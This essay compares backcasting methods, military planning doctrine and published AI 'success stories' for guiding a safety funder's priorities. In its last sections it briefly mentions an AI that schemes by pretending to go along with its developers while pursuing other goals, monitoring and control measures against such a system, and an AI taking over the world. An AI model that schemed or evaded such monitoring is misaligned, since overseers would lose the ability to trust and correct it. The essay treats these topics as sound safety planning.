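These lessons come from only three Dutch projects, all about food or land. Quist considered only completed projects that had involved a wide range of people and produced at least one vision, which excludes any that collapsed earlier. The evidence came from documents and about thirty interviews, mostly with people who had taken part in the projects or their follow-up. Quist had also worked on meat alternatives for the Dutch program and run a backcasting exercise on household food. That could have biased the study, although the household project was the one that did badly.

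The biggest problem is that there was no control group. If the ministries had given €2 million to a well-connected team that wanted to develop meat substitutes, the team might have achieved just as much without first imagining the year 2040. A fair test would give similar teams similar budgets and have only some of them start from a vision.

Such a test would also have to separate the effect of having a vision from the effect of working backward. Quist notes that looking back from the desired future is the least developed part of backcasting, even though the method is named after it. The Dutch approaches included this step but didn't specify how to do it. So a funder who copied these projects would learn a lot about running workshops and finding partners, but not much about tracing the steps that lead to a treaty.

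More recent reports don't fill this gap. Remans and colleagues (2024), in *Backcasting supports cross-sectoral collaboration and social-technical innovation bundling*, describe uses of backcasting in six settings, from a national discussion of food policy to a university course. They take this variety as support for the method's potential. The variety does show that many kinds of people can use backcasting, but the people who applied it also wrote the report, and they could all have found it useful without making better plans.

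### RAND adds history

RAND and the Long Run Institute held a one-day backcasting workshop on AI in Washington in June 2024. In *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance*, Lempert, Welburn and colleagues (2025) explain that they added history because AI might change society more than people can easily imagine. They hoped history would make speculation more realistic, and that seeing how much the present differs from the past would help people believe in a very different future.

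The twelve participants included business leaders, financiers, technologists, government staff and two former members of Congress, one from each party. Most already had some connection to RAND or the institute. The organizers gave them two scenarios in which people are flourishing in 2045. In one, an AI tool collects everyone's opinions and lets billions of people vote directly on public decisions. In the other, people with AI enhancements live happily alongside people without them.

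Participants split into two groups, one for each scenario. They imagined they had written a bestseller in 2045 explaining how this surprising success happened, and a journalist then interviewed a member of each group about the "book." Over lunch they heard about three episodes from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries: machines displacing workers, booms and busts around inventions such as electricity, and the rise of monopolies. In the afternoon they revised their stories.

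The enhancement group's story is a good example of how a concrete path can expose a question. In it, patients ask for AI implants to treat chronic illnesses, regulators approve them, and the implants gradually start to give people abilities that nobody has naturally. The group then asked where treatment ends and enhancement begins, and who should decide which enhancements to allow.

The other group spent much of the morning disputing its scenario, in which the world economy grew twentyfold by 2045, or about 16% a year for twenty years. Participants pointed out that new technology hasn't always raised productivity. The number gave them something definite to criticize, but the organizers had supplied it as part of the ending, so the criticism didn't reveal a missing step.

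By the end of the day, the participants had identified some broad policy themes, such as preventing AI monopolies and cooperating internationally. They also worried that governments lacked the expertise to regulate AI and that universities couldn't afford to reproduce companies' results. A funder could turn those worries into research proposals, but the workshop didn't rank them or produce a research agenda. Most of the themes were already familiar in 2024, and the participants might have named them without imagining 2045.

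Lempert and colleagues thought the historical case studies helped, because the morning groups mostly criticized the scenarios and sketched familiar paths, while the afternoon groups took a broader view. But the afternoon groups had also had several more hours to think, and had probably already raised their objections. Lempert and colleagues say they didn't formally evaluate the effect, and suggest comparing workshops with and without the case studies. They also recommend more detailed scenarios, preferably ones that participants help write.

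The choice of ending limited what the workshop could find. The organizers asked participants to set aside existential risks, and in the voting scenario AI had never become as general as human intelligence. A funder whose main worry is losing control of AI wouldn't learn much by working back from a future in which that problem never arose.

### A Hungarian panel plans back from 2060

In the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, a panel of AI experts in Hungary spent two days on a similar exercise. They came from business, universities and civil society, and all but one were men. Unlike RAND's participants, they wrote the future they worked back from. On the first day they moved between small groups and described ideal futures in short headlines, which researchers combined into a single vision for the panel to review. On the second day the panel set goals for 2060 in four areas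 and listed what would have to happen by 2050, 2040 and 2025. The researchers then mapped how the participants thought everything was connected.

In the panel's vision, AI serves people and nature together, and no small group controls it. Individual well-being is at the center of the map, and ten other factors lead directly to it. The researchers recommended that policymakers use backcasting regularly. They also suggested research on using AI in a "liquid democracy," where people can vote on each issue themselves or hand their vote to a representative. The exercise did not produce a ranked list of research priorities.

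The map is still useful for finding gaps. Some factors have arrows leading out but none leading in, and the researchers call these preconditions. One is that people continue to oversee AI development, even though the panel assumed that AI would be fully capable of developing itself. The map shows what human oversight would make possible but nothing that would bring it about. Many people in AI safety consider keeping that oversight the hardest part of the problem, but here it is a starting assumption. A funder could check any success story for conditions that everything else depends on and that nobody in the story works to achieve.

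The panel also left out some large topics. Nobody mentioned EU regulation, although all the participants were European, and the researchers say that lack of time kept other important issues out of the discussion. As with the RAND workshop, there was no second panel using a different method, so we can't tell whether backcasting led the experts to overlook regulation or they would have overlooked it anyway.

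### Trying out part of the future now

Both AI workshops ended with ideas that other people would have to carry out. As a remedy, Saglietti and colleagues propose combining backcasting with prefiguration, the practice of acting out a desired future in the present. Their examples of prefiguration include ecovillages and people who give up flying to find out how to live well without it. After reviewing 118 publications, they suggest that planners agree on principles, look for places in the present system where change could start, and try living by the principles there. Participants would keep revising the direction as they learned. Saglietti and colleagues present this as a concept that still needs testing.

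An AI company that wants a treaty with inspections could try this by inviting foreign inspectors into one of its data centers now. It might discover within a month that they can't do their job without seeing trade secrets, and a funder would then know to look for a way to check what the computers are doing without revealing them. That would be a more specific research priority than either AI workshop produced, and finding it wouldn't require a complete success story. The trial would be much less useful for learning whether inspectors could catch a country trying to cheat, because a company that invites inspectors in has no reason to hide a data center from them.

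## What military planning doctrine requires of a plan

Quist found that the Dutch backcasting projects never specified how to get from the vision back to the present. Military planners have a written procedure for this. They start from the situation they want at the end of an operation, work out what has to be true before that, and turn the result into orders. They also have a formal test of whether a plan is complete. Military doctrine, the official guidance armed forces write for themselves, is therefore a good place to check whether the completeness requirement is reasonable.

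NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) is the most recent example of military planning doctrine. American planners have *Joint Planning* (2020) for operations that involve several services, and the US Army has its own manuals. The procedures are similar enough to describe together, and commanders can depart from them. According to a notice in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electronic Library*, the US military's online collection of doctrine, doctrine is official advice and "the judgment of the commander is paramount in all situations."

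### Working back from the end state

The end state is the set of conditions that must hold when the operation ends. In NATO's procedure, political leaders supply it, preferably well before they commit forces. It must be achievable and able to sustain itself after the troops leave.

Planners divide the end state into objectives. For each objective they look for decisive conditions, which are circumstances that would give them a marked advantage or bring the objective much closer. Then they work out what has to change to create those conditions, and only then what actions to take. The table applies these levels to an AI treaty with inspections.

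| Level | Question | Inspection example |
|---|---|---|
| End state | What situation would be acceptable at the end? | No country can secretly train a dangerous AI system |
| Objective | What must we achieve to get there? | The leading countries admit inspectors |
| Decisive condition | What would bring the objective much closer? | Inspectors can check a data center without seeing trade secrets |
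| Effect | What has to change, and in whom? | Data center owners stop opposing inspections |
| Action | What could cause that change? | Engineers build an inspection device and try it in one data center |

The action in the last row could easily be one of the funder's ten proposals. Anyone who reads the table from the bottom up can see what the project is for and challenge it, for example by asking whether owners have other reasons to keep inspectors out.

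Planners then arrange the decisive conditions in order along lines of operation, the paths that lead to each objective. American planners also use lines of effort, which group tasks by purpose rather than location. A plan for a treaty might have one line of effort for inspection technology and another for diplomacy.

At this point planners also work forwards. The US Marine Corps's *Planning* (1997) describes reverse planning, which starts from the desired outcome, and forward planning, which starts from the present and looks for the next feasible step. Planners are expected to combine the two. Planners who only work backwards can end up with a first step that nobody can take. To catch this early, NATO planners compare the forces their design needs with the forces they are likely to get, and tell the commander about any serious mismatch.

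### Several courses of action and one choice

A course of action is one way of carrying out the mission, with particular forces taking particular steps in a particular order. NATO staff usually form teams to produce several of these. They describe each in broad terms at first, and it has to pass five tests before the commander sees it:

- Feasibility: is it possible with the time, space and resources that planners are likely to have?
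- Acceptability: are the likely gains worth the costs, including casualties?
- Completeness: does it answer the basic questions about who does what?
- Exclusivity: does it differ enough from the others to make a comparison useful?
- Suitability: does it accomplish the mission and follow the commander's guidance?

The U.S. Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (2022) has essentially the same five tests, although it calls exclusivity "distinguishable." This test prevents a familiar trick in which the staff prepares the plan it wants and adds two bad ones to reach the required number. A funder could do the same by writing one serious success story and two that nobody would choose.

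The staff then wargames each course of action by playing it against an opponent's likely responses. Ideally, NATO planners would test every course against both the opponent's most likely response and its most dangerous one. For the inspection treaty, the most likely response might be that a country delays every visit by a month, and the most dangerous might be that it signs the treaty and builds a hidden data center. A story could work well against one of these responses and fail completely against the other.

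Wargames take a lot of time and staff, and NATO warns that their results neither validate nor invalidate a plan. Planners should treat the results as pointers to risks and opportunities. This is sensible because players can only try responses they think of.

The staff then compares the courses of action against the same criteria and recommends one. The commander can accept it, change it, merge it with another, or ask for a new one. In an urgent situation, the commander can tell the staff at the beginning to develop only one course of action. Otherwise, the planners consider several stories before adopting a mainline.

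### What "complete" demands

To be complete under NATO's test, a course of action must cover "when, who, what, why, where and (to a limited extent) how." The limit on "how" matters for the dispute over AI because most of the work of writing a full success story would be explaining how each step happens.

The American version is somewhat stricter. *Joint Planning* also asks how, without the qualification, and requires a complete course of action to include the following:

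- objectives, desired effects and tasks;
- the major forces it needs;
- concepts for deploying, using and supplying them;
- estimates of how long the objectives will take;
- the military end state and criteria for success.

This is still an outline. Planners need a concept for supplying the force, but don't have to schedule every truck before the commander chooses.

The military test of completeness covers roughly the first two of the four possible meanings of "complete" for a success story. A plan has to name every step and make someone responsible for each. Planners test feasibility separately, and they deal with contingencies later and only in part.

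Doctrine also has the commander choose a course of action before the staff writes a detailed plan. *ATP 5-0.2-1*, an Army guide for staff officers, lists comparing courses of action as step five of the planning procedure, approving one as step six, and producing orders as step seven. In NATO planning, the commander likewise chooses before the staff writes the concept of operations, and the detailed operation plan comes after that. Staff who wrote a full plan for each of three courses of action would throw most of their work away.

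Military practice therefore supports strength (b) of the completeness requirement, under which the funder sketches the whole path first and adds detail later. It gives little support to (a), which forbids any ranking until the story is fully specified. But a course of action that stopped halfway, for example at "then we alert the government", would also fail, because it leaves out who in the government does what, and why.

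NATO also limits how long planning can take. When headquarters plan one after another, each should use at most a third of the available time to reach its commander's decision, leaving the rest for the people who have to work out their own parts. Under this rule, a funder that had to announce grants in six weeks would finish the outline in two and give researchers four to adapt their proposals. Under (a), the funder could easily use all six weeks to write the story, leaving researchers no time to respond to it.

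### Less detail further away

The Marine Corps's *Planning* matches the type of planning to how uncertain the future is. For near events, Marines do commitment planning, deciding what they will do and assigning resources to it. Further ahead, they do contingency planning, preparing for several possibilities without committing to any. For the most distant and uncertain events, they do orientation planning, which mostly means studying the situation and keeping preliminary plans flexible. The common mistakes listed in the US Army's *The Operations Process* (2019) include trying to dictate events too far ahead and planning in too much detail.

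The one large exception is the end state, which planners define first even though it is the most distant point in the plan. They need to know fairly precisely which conditions must hold then, but the stretch just before it can stay vague. For AI, a funder might decide exactly which grants to make this year, prepare two or three options for the year after next, and describe the last few years before the goal in a paragraph.

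Planners use branches and sequels to cover some of the uncertainty in between. In NATO's terms, a branch is an alternative within one phase of an operation, prepared for a particular setback or opportunity. A sequel is an operation that could follow, depending on how the current one turns out.

Planners attach a branch to a decision point and list the information that would trigger the decision, so that people know when to switch to it. In one NATO example, the commander should consider moving supplies to a backup base if the threat of a ground attack has disrupted the main base for more than two weeks, the backup base is ready, the host country can guard it, and the commander has the authority to move.

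The example includes signs that the original plan is failing and signs that the alternative is ready, and people probably forget the second kind more often. Suppose the funder's mainline is the inspection treaty and the branch is that chip-making countries refuse to sell to unsafe developers. The funder could decide to move money to the branch if treaty talks haven't begun by the end of 2028 and at least two of those countries have passed laws that let them restrict sales. If the talks fail but the laws don't exist, the funder should pay for work on the laws first.

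Planners prepare branches only for setbacks that they can foresee and that would matter, so a success story with three branches can be good enough even if its uncertain features could combine in 64 ways.

### Assumptions that hold up the plan

Planners make assumptions about what they can't know in advance. NATO accepts an assumption only if it is logical, realistic and necessary for planning to continue, and forbids planners to assume away a critical problem, such as an opponent's main strength. If an assumption turns out to be false, the planners need a branch, which is a contingency option built into the plan.

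Under that rule, an AI treaty plan could not rely on the assumption that "inspectors will be able to detect cheating." But the rule only helps if someone writes the assumption down. The earlier four-step story went from the treaty to success without explicitly including the assumption that inspection would work.

In *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993), James Dewar, Carl Builder and colleagues at RAND described a method they had developed for finding such assumptions in the US Army's long-range plans. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force a major change of plan, and vulnerable if something plausible could make it fail before the plan ends. The method has five steps, illustrated here with an invented town.

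The town plans to open a school in six years. A developer will build 900 homes nearby, and the town expects 0.3 schoolchildren per home, or 270 children. The existing school has 120 free places.

1. *Find the load-bearing assumptions.* If the developer builds only 400 homes, they will contain 120 children, who will all fit into the existing school. The assumption of 900 homes is therefore load-bearing. The assumption that most parents will drive their children to school isn't, because if it is wrong the town only needs a smaller parking lot.
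2. *Find the vulnerable ones.* The plan would also collapse if the law no longer required children to go to school, but that is very unlikely within six years. The developer could easily run out of money or buyers.
3. *Choose signposts.* A signpost is an event that shows that an assumption is becoming more or less vulnerable. The town decides to watch whether the developer has started at least 300 homes by the end of the second year.
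4. *Take shaping actions.* These help to keep an assumption true. The town offers to build the access road early if the developer signs a contract to finish 600 homes by the end of the fourth year.
5. *Take hedging actions.* These prepare for the assumption's failure. The town pays an architect to design a small extension to the existing school, which would be enough if the developer builds 500 homes and 150 children arrive.

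Shaping and hedging can sound alike, but they are useful in opposite situations. If the developer goes bankrupt after 500 homes, the early road hasn't saved the plan, but the drawings for the extension become useful. If all 900 homes are built, the drawings were a waste of money.

The treaty story has its own load-bearing assumption, that training a dangerous AI system takes a large data center which inspectors can find. This assumption is vulnerable because researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same computing power. A signpost would be a team matching a recent leading model with a small fraction of its computing power. Governments could shape the future by tracking where advanced chips go, and a funder could hedge by supporting defenses against dangerous systems that nobody detected in time.

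Dewar's method requires a plan, which favors writing a success story, but the plan can be short. The town's plan fits in one sentence, and specifying the color of the classrooms wouldn't have revealed any more load-bearing assumptions. The evidence for the method seems to come from practical use, without a controlled test of whether people who follow it miss fewer assumptions. The first step, identifying the assumptions, is also the hardest because people tend to overlook the ones they share with everyone else in the room.

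### Objections from inside the military

In August 2008, General James Mattis, who led US Joint Forces Command, told his staff to stop using effects-based operations in training and in developing doctrine. Planners using this approach chose a change they wanted in an opponent's behavior and traced the chain of causes that would produce it. They relied on maps of the opponent's political, military, economic and other systems to predict how striking one would affect the rest.

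In *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-Based Operations* (2008), Mattis argued that effects-based operations assumed "a level of unachievable predictability" and required more knowledge of the opponent than anyone could get. He thought reliance on such ideas had contributed to Israel's poor results in its 2006 war in Lebanon. He still considered parts of the approach useful for closed systems such as power grids, where engineers can work out what will happen when one part fails.

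Two US Air Force officers, Paul Carpenter and William Andrews, replied in *Effects-Based Operations: Combat Proven* (2009) that the approach had worked in real campaigns, including the 1991 Gulf War, and that Mattis was blaming it for how some people had misused it. Neither side clearly won the dispute. NATO still has planners work back from conditions to effects to actions and study how an opponent's systems connect, but it also accepts that no planning process can accurately predict results.

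Mattis's distinction is useful for success stories, which usually contain both kinds of system. A seal on a chip is a fairly closed system, so engineers can start from the result they want, a seal that no one can remove without leaving a trace, and work back from it. How a parliament will react to a serious AI accident is much harder to predict. If the funder writes six steps from the accident to the treaty, the sixth will probably be close to worthless, however much work went into it.

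Other critics object to fixing the end state first. Janine Davidson, a former Pentagon official, argues in *Civil-Military Friction and Presidential Decision Making* (2013) that military planners expect a president to give them a clear goal before they develop options, while presidents want to see options before they decide on a goal, so each side waits for the other. Like these presidents, Lindblom's official needs to compare actual policies before he can rank his goals.

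Everett Dolman goes further in *Pure Strategy* (2005), arguing that strategy has no final victory, because politics goes on after every war, and that strategists should seek continuing advantage rather than an end. NATO has moved some way in this direction, and now describes a continuous range of competition between countries and a mindset of ongoing campaigns instead of separate operations. But it keeps the end state, and has commanders check repeatedly whether the original one is still valid and attainable.

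Dolman's criticism applies to an AI treaty, since countries would have to keep enforcing it for as long as the technology was dangerous. It applies less to using a success story to choose research, because a funder can work back from "inspections are working in 2040" without treating 2040 as the end, as long as someone also asks who will pay the inspectors after that.

### Is it worth comparing several options?

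The full procedure is slow, and Gary Klein, who devised the premortem, doubts that experts need most of it. In the 1980s, Klein and colleagues interviewed 26 experienced fire commanders about 156 decisions. For about 80% of those decisions, the commander hadn't compared options. Instead, commanders recognized the type of situation, thought of something that usually works, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead if they saw no problem.

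This works only if the first idea is usually good. In *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess* (1995), Klein, Wolf and colleagues asked skilled chess players to think aloud while they chose moves in four positions. The first moves they thought of were much better than random legal moves. *Take the First* (2003), by Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab, found a similar pattern among 85 young handball players, who watched videos of attacks and said what the player with the ball should do. Their first options tended to be better than their later ones, so players who thought of more options could end up rejecting a good one for a worse one.

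John Schmitt, a former Marine officer, worked with Klein to turn the idea into a planning method. The commander proposes one course of action, and the staff works out the details and wargames it instead of developing alternatives. Similarly, the cadets in the premortem study took one plan and looked for ways it could fail.

Peter Thunholm, a Swedish officer and researcher, tested a method of this kind with army planning teams. Ross, Klein, Thunholm and colleagues report in *The Recognition-Primed Decision Model* (2004) that teams developing a single option planned about 20% faster than teams using the full procedure, and that their plans were somewhat bolder and better suited to the situation. However, Thunholm had helped design the method he was testing. The plans were also for exercises, so the comparison doesn't show which ones would have succeeded against a real opponent.

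Klein later worked with Daniel Kahneman, who was much more skeptical of intuition, to find out when each of them was right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that people can trust an expert's intuition when the environment is regular enough to learn and the expert has had long practice with good feedback. Fire commanders and chess players meet both conditions, but people who plan for the AI transition meet neither, because it hasn't happened before and nobody has received feedback on an attempt.

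The first idea for a success story therefore deserves less trust than the first idea in chess. A vivid first story could come from something the planner read last week as easily as from expertise. This is a reason to follow the slower procedure and write several courses of action when choosing a mainline. A funder can still rely on an experienced engineer's first idea for a narrow step, such as how to build a tamper-proof seal.

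### When nobody is in command

A commander can usually order those named in a military plan to do their part. If the plan says the navy will clear a harbor, the navy has to try. When a funder writes that AI companies will admit inspectors, that is only a prediction. The completeness test is therefore too easy for an AI success story, because a funder can name someone for every task without getting anyone to do it. The story also needs to explain why each of them would agree.

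NATO has a mild version of this problem. Member countries decide which forces to contribute and can restrict how commanders use them. They also choose whether to offer cyberattacks, so planners don't know in advance which ones will be available. Commanders may also depend on civilian organizations they don't control.

NATO sends its members a list of the forces an operation requires, including when and where it needs them, and waits for offers. It also has planners identify essential conditions that the commander can't influence. Both lists would be useful for an AI success story. A funder could publish what the story needs from each company and government, with dates, and see who responds. If nobody offers to host the first inspection, the funder learns of a gap in the story that months of writing might not reveal.

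But the funder shouldn't expect as many offers as NATO gets. Its members have promised to defend one another and share a headquarters that can settle disputes. AI companies compete for customers, and some of the governments in the story regard one another as enemies. Nearly every step would therefore go on the list of conditions the funder can't influence.

A successful AI transition also has no precedent. Every military operation is new in some ways, but planners know from experience how long it takes to move a brigade and what a ceasefire looks like, so they can judge feasibility reasonably well. NATO has them adjust or reject any course of action that fails a feasibility test. An AI success story would almost certainly fail that test because it contains gaps.

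A commander who has to act next month is right to reject a plan that fails the feasibility test, but a funder writes the story to find the steps that fail. A funder who borrows the procedure should keep the completeness test but use the feasibility test to sort the steps instead of rejecting the story. Steps that people already know how to carry out need someone willing to do them, and the others need research. If a step looks impossible even with research, the funder should look for another course of action.

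## Published success stories for AI compared

Nobody has made the authors of AI success stories pass a test like NATO's, but a funder can ask similar questions about each story and see where the answers run out. Seven questions are enough to catch most of the omissions in the earlier examples:

- Who builds the powerful systems?
- How do people make those systems trustworthy?
- Where does the time to do this come from?
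- What stops less careful developers?
- How does power stay dispersed?
- What does the end look like?
- What happens if a step fails?

Most of the stories weren't meant to answer all seven questions. Some listed several possible endings without choosing one, others planned for a single careful company, and the leaders of two AI companies were mainly arguing for new rules. A story may therefore leave a question unanswered on purpose, but a funder who adopts it as a mainline still has to answer that question.

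### Lists of possible endings

In 2019 Wei Dai, a longtime participant in debates about AI safety, pointed out that researchers often say they want to build safe and efficient AI without meaning the same thing by it. To make their aims clearer and easier to compare, Dai collected five types of success story that people had told over the years:

- *Sovereign singleton*: an AI takes over the world and runs it according to human values.
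- *Pivotal tool*: an AI carries out one decisive but limited task, then waits for instructions.
- *Corrigible contender*: an AI follows its users' short-term wishes and competes with other people's AI systems.
- *Interim quality-of-life improver*: countries agree to limit AI, and use fairly safe systems to cure diseases while researchers work out how to build stronger ones.
- *Research assistant*: a project with a small lead builds AI that helps with its research, which increases the lead.

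Dai rated the types on criteria that included how hard the safety problem would be, how large a lead the builders would need, and how much would depend on people using the AI wisely, but did not rank any research. One reader replied that the field was so young that most technical work could contribute to most of the stories. If so, the list wouldn't have changed much for a funder in 2019.

It did help people find gaps. In the discussion, one participant argued that the world would be much safer if a pivotal tool shut down every dangerous rival project. Another asked what would happen next, since the owners would have an extremely powerful AI that obeys orders, many governments would want it, and the shutdown itself would have destabilized world politics.

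Of the five success stories, the research assistant has lasted best. Dai saw it as a way to reach one of the more definitive endings, and most later plans depend on it.

Katzke and Bullock's three theories of victory from 2024 are closer to full stories, because each has an ending and a strategy. In the first, countries agree not to develop AI beyond a certain level and enforce this by controlling computing power. In the second, a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency that uses one, enforces safety on everyone else. In the third, defensive acceleration, governments favor technologies that protect people, such as better cybersecurity, so that defense stays ahead of attack.

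They are unusually precise about the ending. People should be able to expect hundreds or thousands of years before AI causes a permanent catastrophe, and should still be free to change course during that time. They argue that deterrence between nuclear powers fails this standard because it only works as long as the leaders act rationally.

Katzke and Bullock found several gaps by describing the strategies. They don't know who should build the enforcement agency or how to make sure it represents humanity's interests, and they point out that people often can't tell in advance whether a technology will help defenders or attackers. A reader found that the first theory has the same weakness as the treaty story. Better algorithms would eventually let people build dangerous systems on laptops and phones, so the ban would have to cover those too. The reader thought controlling data centers might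 be enough for 10 or 20 years. The reader could spot the problem because Katzke and Bullock had written down what the ban would control.

They describe their priorities less specifically than their gaps. They suggest raising public awareness of AI risk and strengthening organizations that work on AI governance, because both would help under several theories. A funder could spend its whole budget on these priorities without paying anyone to design the enforcement agency.

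*Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, a report by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares nine strategies. It rates how feasible each strategy is and how well it deals with the dangers of takeover by misaligned AI, war, and a small group gaining too much power. According to BlueDot's *Visions of Victory*, the nine differ mainly in whether companies or governments are in control and whether development is centralized.

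Delaney and colleagues also ask which policies make sense under many of the strategies. Better cybersecurity at AI companies is desirable under almost all of them, while a bigger American lead over China is less desirable under strategies that try to preserve a balance of power between countries. So the funder described at the beginning could back the team that protects AI models from theft without choosing a mainline. The ratings are subjective, though, and the comparison only covers policies someone has already thought of.

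### Plans for a careful company

Four other authors tell stories with the same middle, in which an AI company builds systems that can do research about as well as people, makes them safe enough to use, and has them do much of the remaining safety research.

Holden Karnofsky's stories from 2022 and 2023 assume that very powerful AI arrives soon, in a world much like the present one. Two of them also assume that the most important people make good decisions, and another outlines how things could go well even if the AI safety field hardly grows. In his picture, careful developers first have to make safe AI that is roughly as capable as people. They then have to prevent anyone else from deploying a dangerous system, which they do by joining together until they outnumber the careless developers.

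Karnofsky's playbook has four priorities: alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful but careful AI company, and information security. He describes how standards could develop in the most detail. In his scenario, a few companies voluntarily promise not to deploy certain dangerous systems without strong evidence of safety. Companies that refuse hurt their reputations and have trouble hiring. Governments then recruit the people who designed the standards and write the standards into law, and the United States pushes other countries to comply, with sanctions or even cyberattacks if necessary.

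For each priority, Karnofsky considers how much a big success would help if work on the other three went badly. This answers the last of the seven questions better than most plans do, though Karnofsky doesn't call the playbook a plan. Karnofsky admits that supporting a careful AI company only makes sense if its leaders deserve trust, and that there is no failsafe way to find out whether they do. Karnofsky is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, and disclosed this as a personal interest.

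Sam Bowman wrote *The Checklist* in 2024, while leading a safety research group at Anthropic. It describes what Anthropic or a similar company would have to do, in three chapters divided by how capable the company's best models are. The first chapter covers preparation. In the second, AI can replace people in any job they could do remotely, and it does much of the safety research. In the third, AI is far more capable than people.

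The later chapters change what the company should do in the first, which is the effect supporters of backcasting hope for. Bowman wasn't sure that keeping research findings secret mattered much yet, but he thought it was likely to become important in the second chapter and knew it would be difficult, so he wanted the company to start early, "if only as practice." Someone who looked only at the company's present needs would probably have ranked secrecy lower.

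Bowman also described a gap that Anthropic couldn't fill. He imagined another company copying Anthropic's safety policy and putting someone who thinks the dangers are mostly nonsense in charge of it. A good policy would still make that company behave safely, or at least fail visibly. For this, Bowman wanted independent organizations that can judge whether a system is safe, and that people trust so widely that a company looks suspicious if it avoids them. Anthropic couldn't do much to create such organizations because it would have a conflict of interest. Identifying the gap was useful because a funder could help fill it.

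The third chapter has no checklist. Bowman hoped that the company would have no major decisions left by then, and wanted any that remained to go to institutions with democratic legitimacy, possibly ones that don't exist yet.

Josh Clymer's 2025 plan is for an imaginary company called Magma, whose only aim is to reduce extreme risks from AI. The plan ends when one of three things happens: AI makes Magma's researchers obsolete, the leading companies agree on a long pause, or Magma slows down alone and falls behind, which Clymer calls self-destruction. The plan has what NATO planners would call branches. Magma should always choose a pause if others are likely to join. If they aren't, it should carry on as long as it can keep up with the leaders. If it is about to fall behind for good, it should spend far more on safety and on warning governments while people still listen.

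Clymer ranks safety work by how much it helps for the resources it takes, how easily other companies could use it, and how much it gains from an early start. Applying the last criterion requires a story about the future. For example, security features inside chips take years to develop, so Magma should begin now. Defenses against hostile AI rank lower because AI systems powerful enough to make these defenses necessary should also be able to help build them. The top priorities are telling people about the risks, preparing to use AI systems for safety research, and preparing extreme security.

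This exercise also exposed a gap in thinking about how to evaluate safety. If AI makes safety research ten times faster for eight months, researchers get the equivalent of more than six years of progress, but Clymer expected companies to waste much of this help because very few people had thought hard about evaluating safety. A reader realized that they had held two incompatible beliefs: that other companies would ignore Magma if it shut down, and that Magma should shut down immediately.

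### A plan without governments

Marius Hobbhahn's January 2025 plan exposed some gaps but hid others. In it, one or a few projects, almost certainly in the United States, build AI that can replace top researchers. The US government helps protect the projects, and the public can't use their best models. Their AI does a hundred years' worth of safety research in less than a year, and the projects use the results to make the next system safe. Hobbhahn assumed that nobody would stop racing, and asked what a company should do if it was willing to accept a delay of at most three months.

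At a minimum, the first AI that greatly speeds up safety research must not be successfully scheming, which means pretending to go along with its developers while pursuing other goals. The company also has to stop anyone from stealing the model. The first layer of the plan contains the work Hobbhahn considered essential:

- keeping the AI's written reasoning honest and readable;
- monitoring what the AI does and why;
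- restrictions that work even if the AI is scheming;
- research on scheming;
- tests for dangerous abilities;
- security.

The second layer includes better versions of current alignment methods, basic research such as working out what happens inside a model, more openness about safety plans, and a stronger safety culture. Hobbhahn put basic research there because he thought it too risky to depend on with only two or three years left. Monitoring is in the first layer because it seemed to need few resources and nobody had tried very hard to make it work. Hobbhahn wanted every AI company to have a full team on it. A funder without a success story or a deadline could easily have ranked basic research above monitoring.

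One commenter liked the post but objected that it assumed governments would not react in time. The plan therefore left out work that could make the US government more likely to get involved, or to do something useful if it did. The commenter suggested a second plan with government oversight as the main tool. Hobbhahn replied that writing the post had been a good exercise for prioritization, and that a similar post about governance might show what to prioritize there.

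So the same story helped Hobbhahn find neglected work on monitoring but left out a whole field. This is only one case, and the benefit is self-reported. It also isn't a clear example of fixation, because Hobbhahn chose the assumption deliberately and wrote it down, which allowed the commenter to object to it. The students who put straws in their coffee cups presumably hadn't decided to ignore the instructions. But a funder who adopted the post's priorities and forgot the assumption would make the same mistake as someone who had never thought of governments.

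Hobbhahn described the assumptions as conservative, and it is cautious not to rely on help that may never come, but it's a mistake to treat work on getting that help as worthless. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the government steps in, and that this would raise the chance of a good outcome from 30% to 60%. A project that raises the chance of government action from 10% to 20% adds 0.1 × 30 = 3 percentage points. A monitoring project that adds 4 points, but only if the government stays out, adds 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 points overall. Monitoring still adds more, but within Hobbhahn's story the government project would score zero.

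Other readers found gaps too. One noted that only nine weeks after a leading American model came out, the Chinese company DeepSeek released one about as good, and asked how the safety research would stop someone else from building a dangerous system. Another questioned the claim that a plan without the whole first layer would very likely end in catastrophe, arguing that readable reasoning and good monitoring might be enough to catch the first scheming system. Hobbhahn accepted the point and said it was more accurate to call the risk unacceptably high. BlueDot expects specific plans to attract this kind of correction.

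### Two statements from November 2026

On November 30, 2026, the leaders of two AI companies published proposals for limiting how fast AI advances. They had more power to carry out their ideas than any of the earlier authors.

Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes as chief executive of Anthropic. He considers a halt to AI development both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he wants to slow it down. He proposes a law with five main elements:

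- risk assessments;
- testing and auditing;
- outside evaluators who work inside AI companies with much the same access as employees;
- a speed limit to prevent AI from taking over its own improvement completely;
- control over the pace of the most advanced AI.

Parts of Karnofsky's story about standards have come true. AI companies published voluntary safety frameworks, and one of their leaders is now asking for a law. Amodei also describes how hiring spreads good practices. When candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies usually become more interested in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which makes other companies race too. That objection applies equally to Clymer's advice that Magma advance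 its AI about as fast as it can in the early years.

Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this a very substantial delay, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese developers kept going at the same speed, US companies could take four to eight such breaks before losing their lead.

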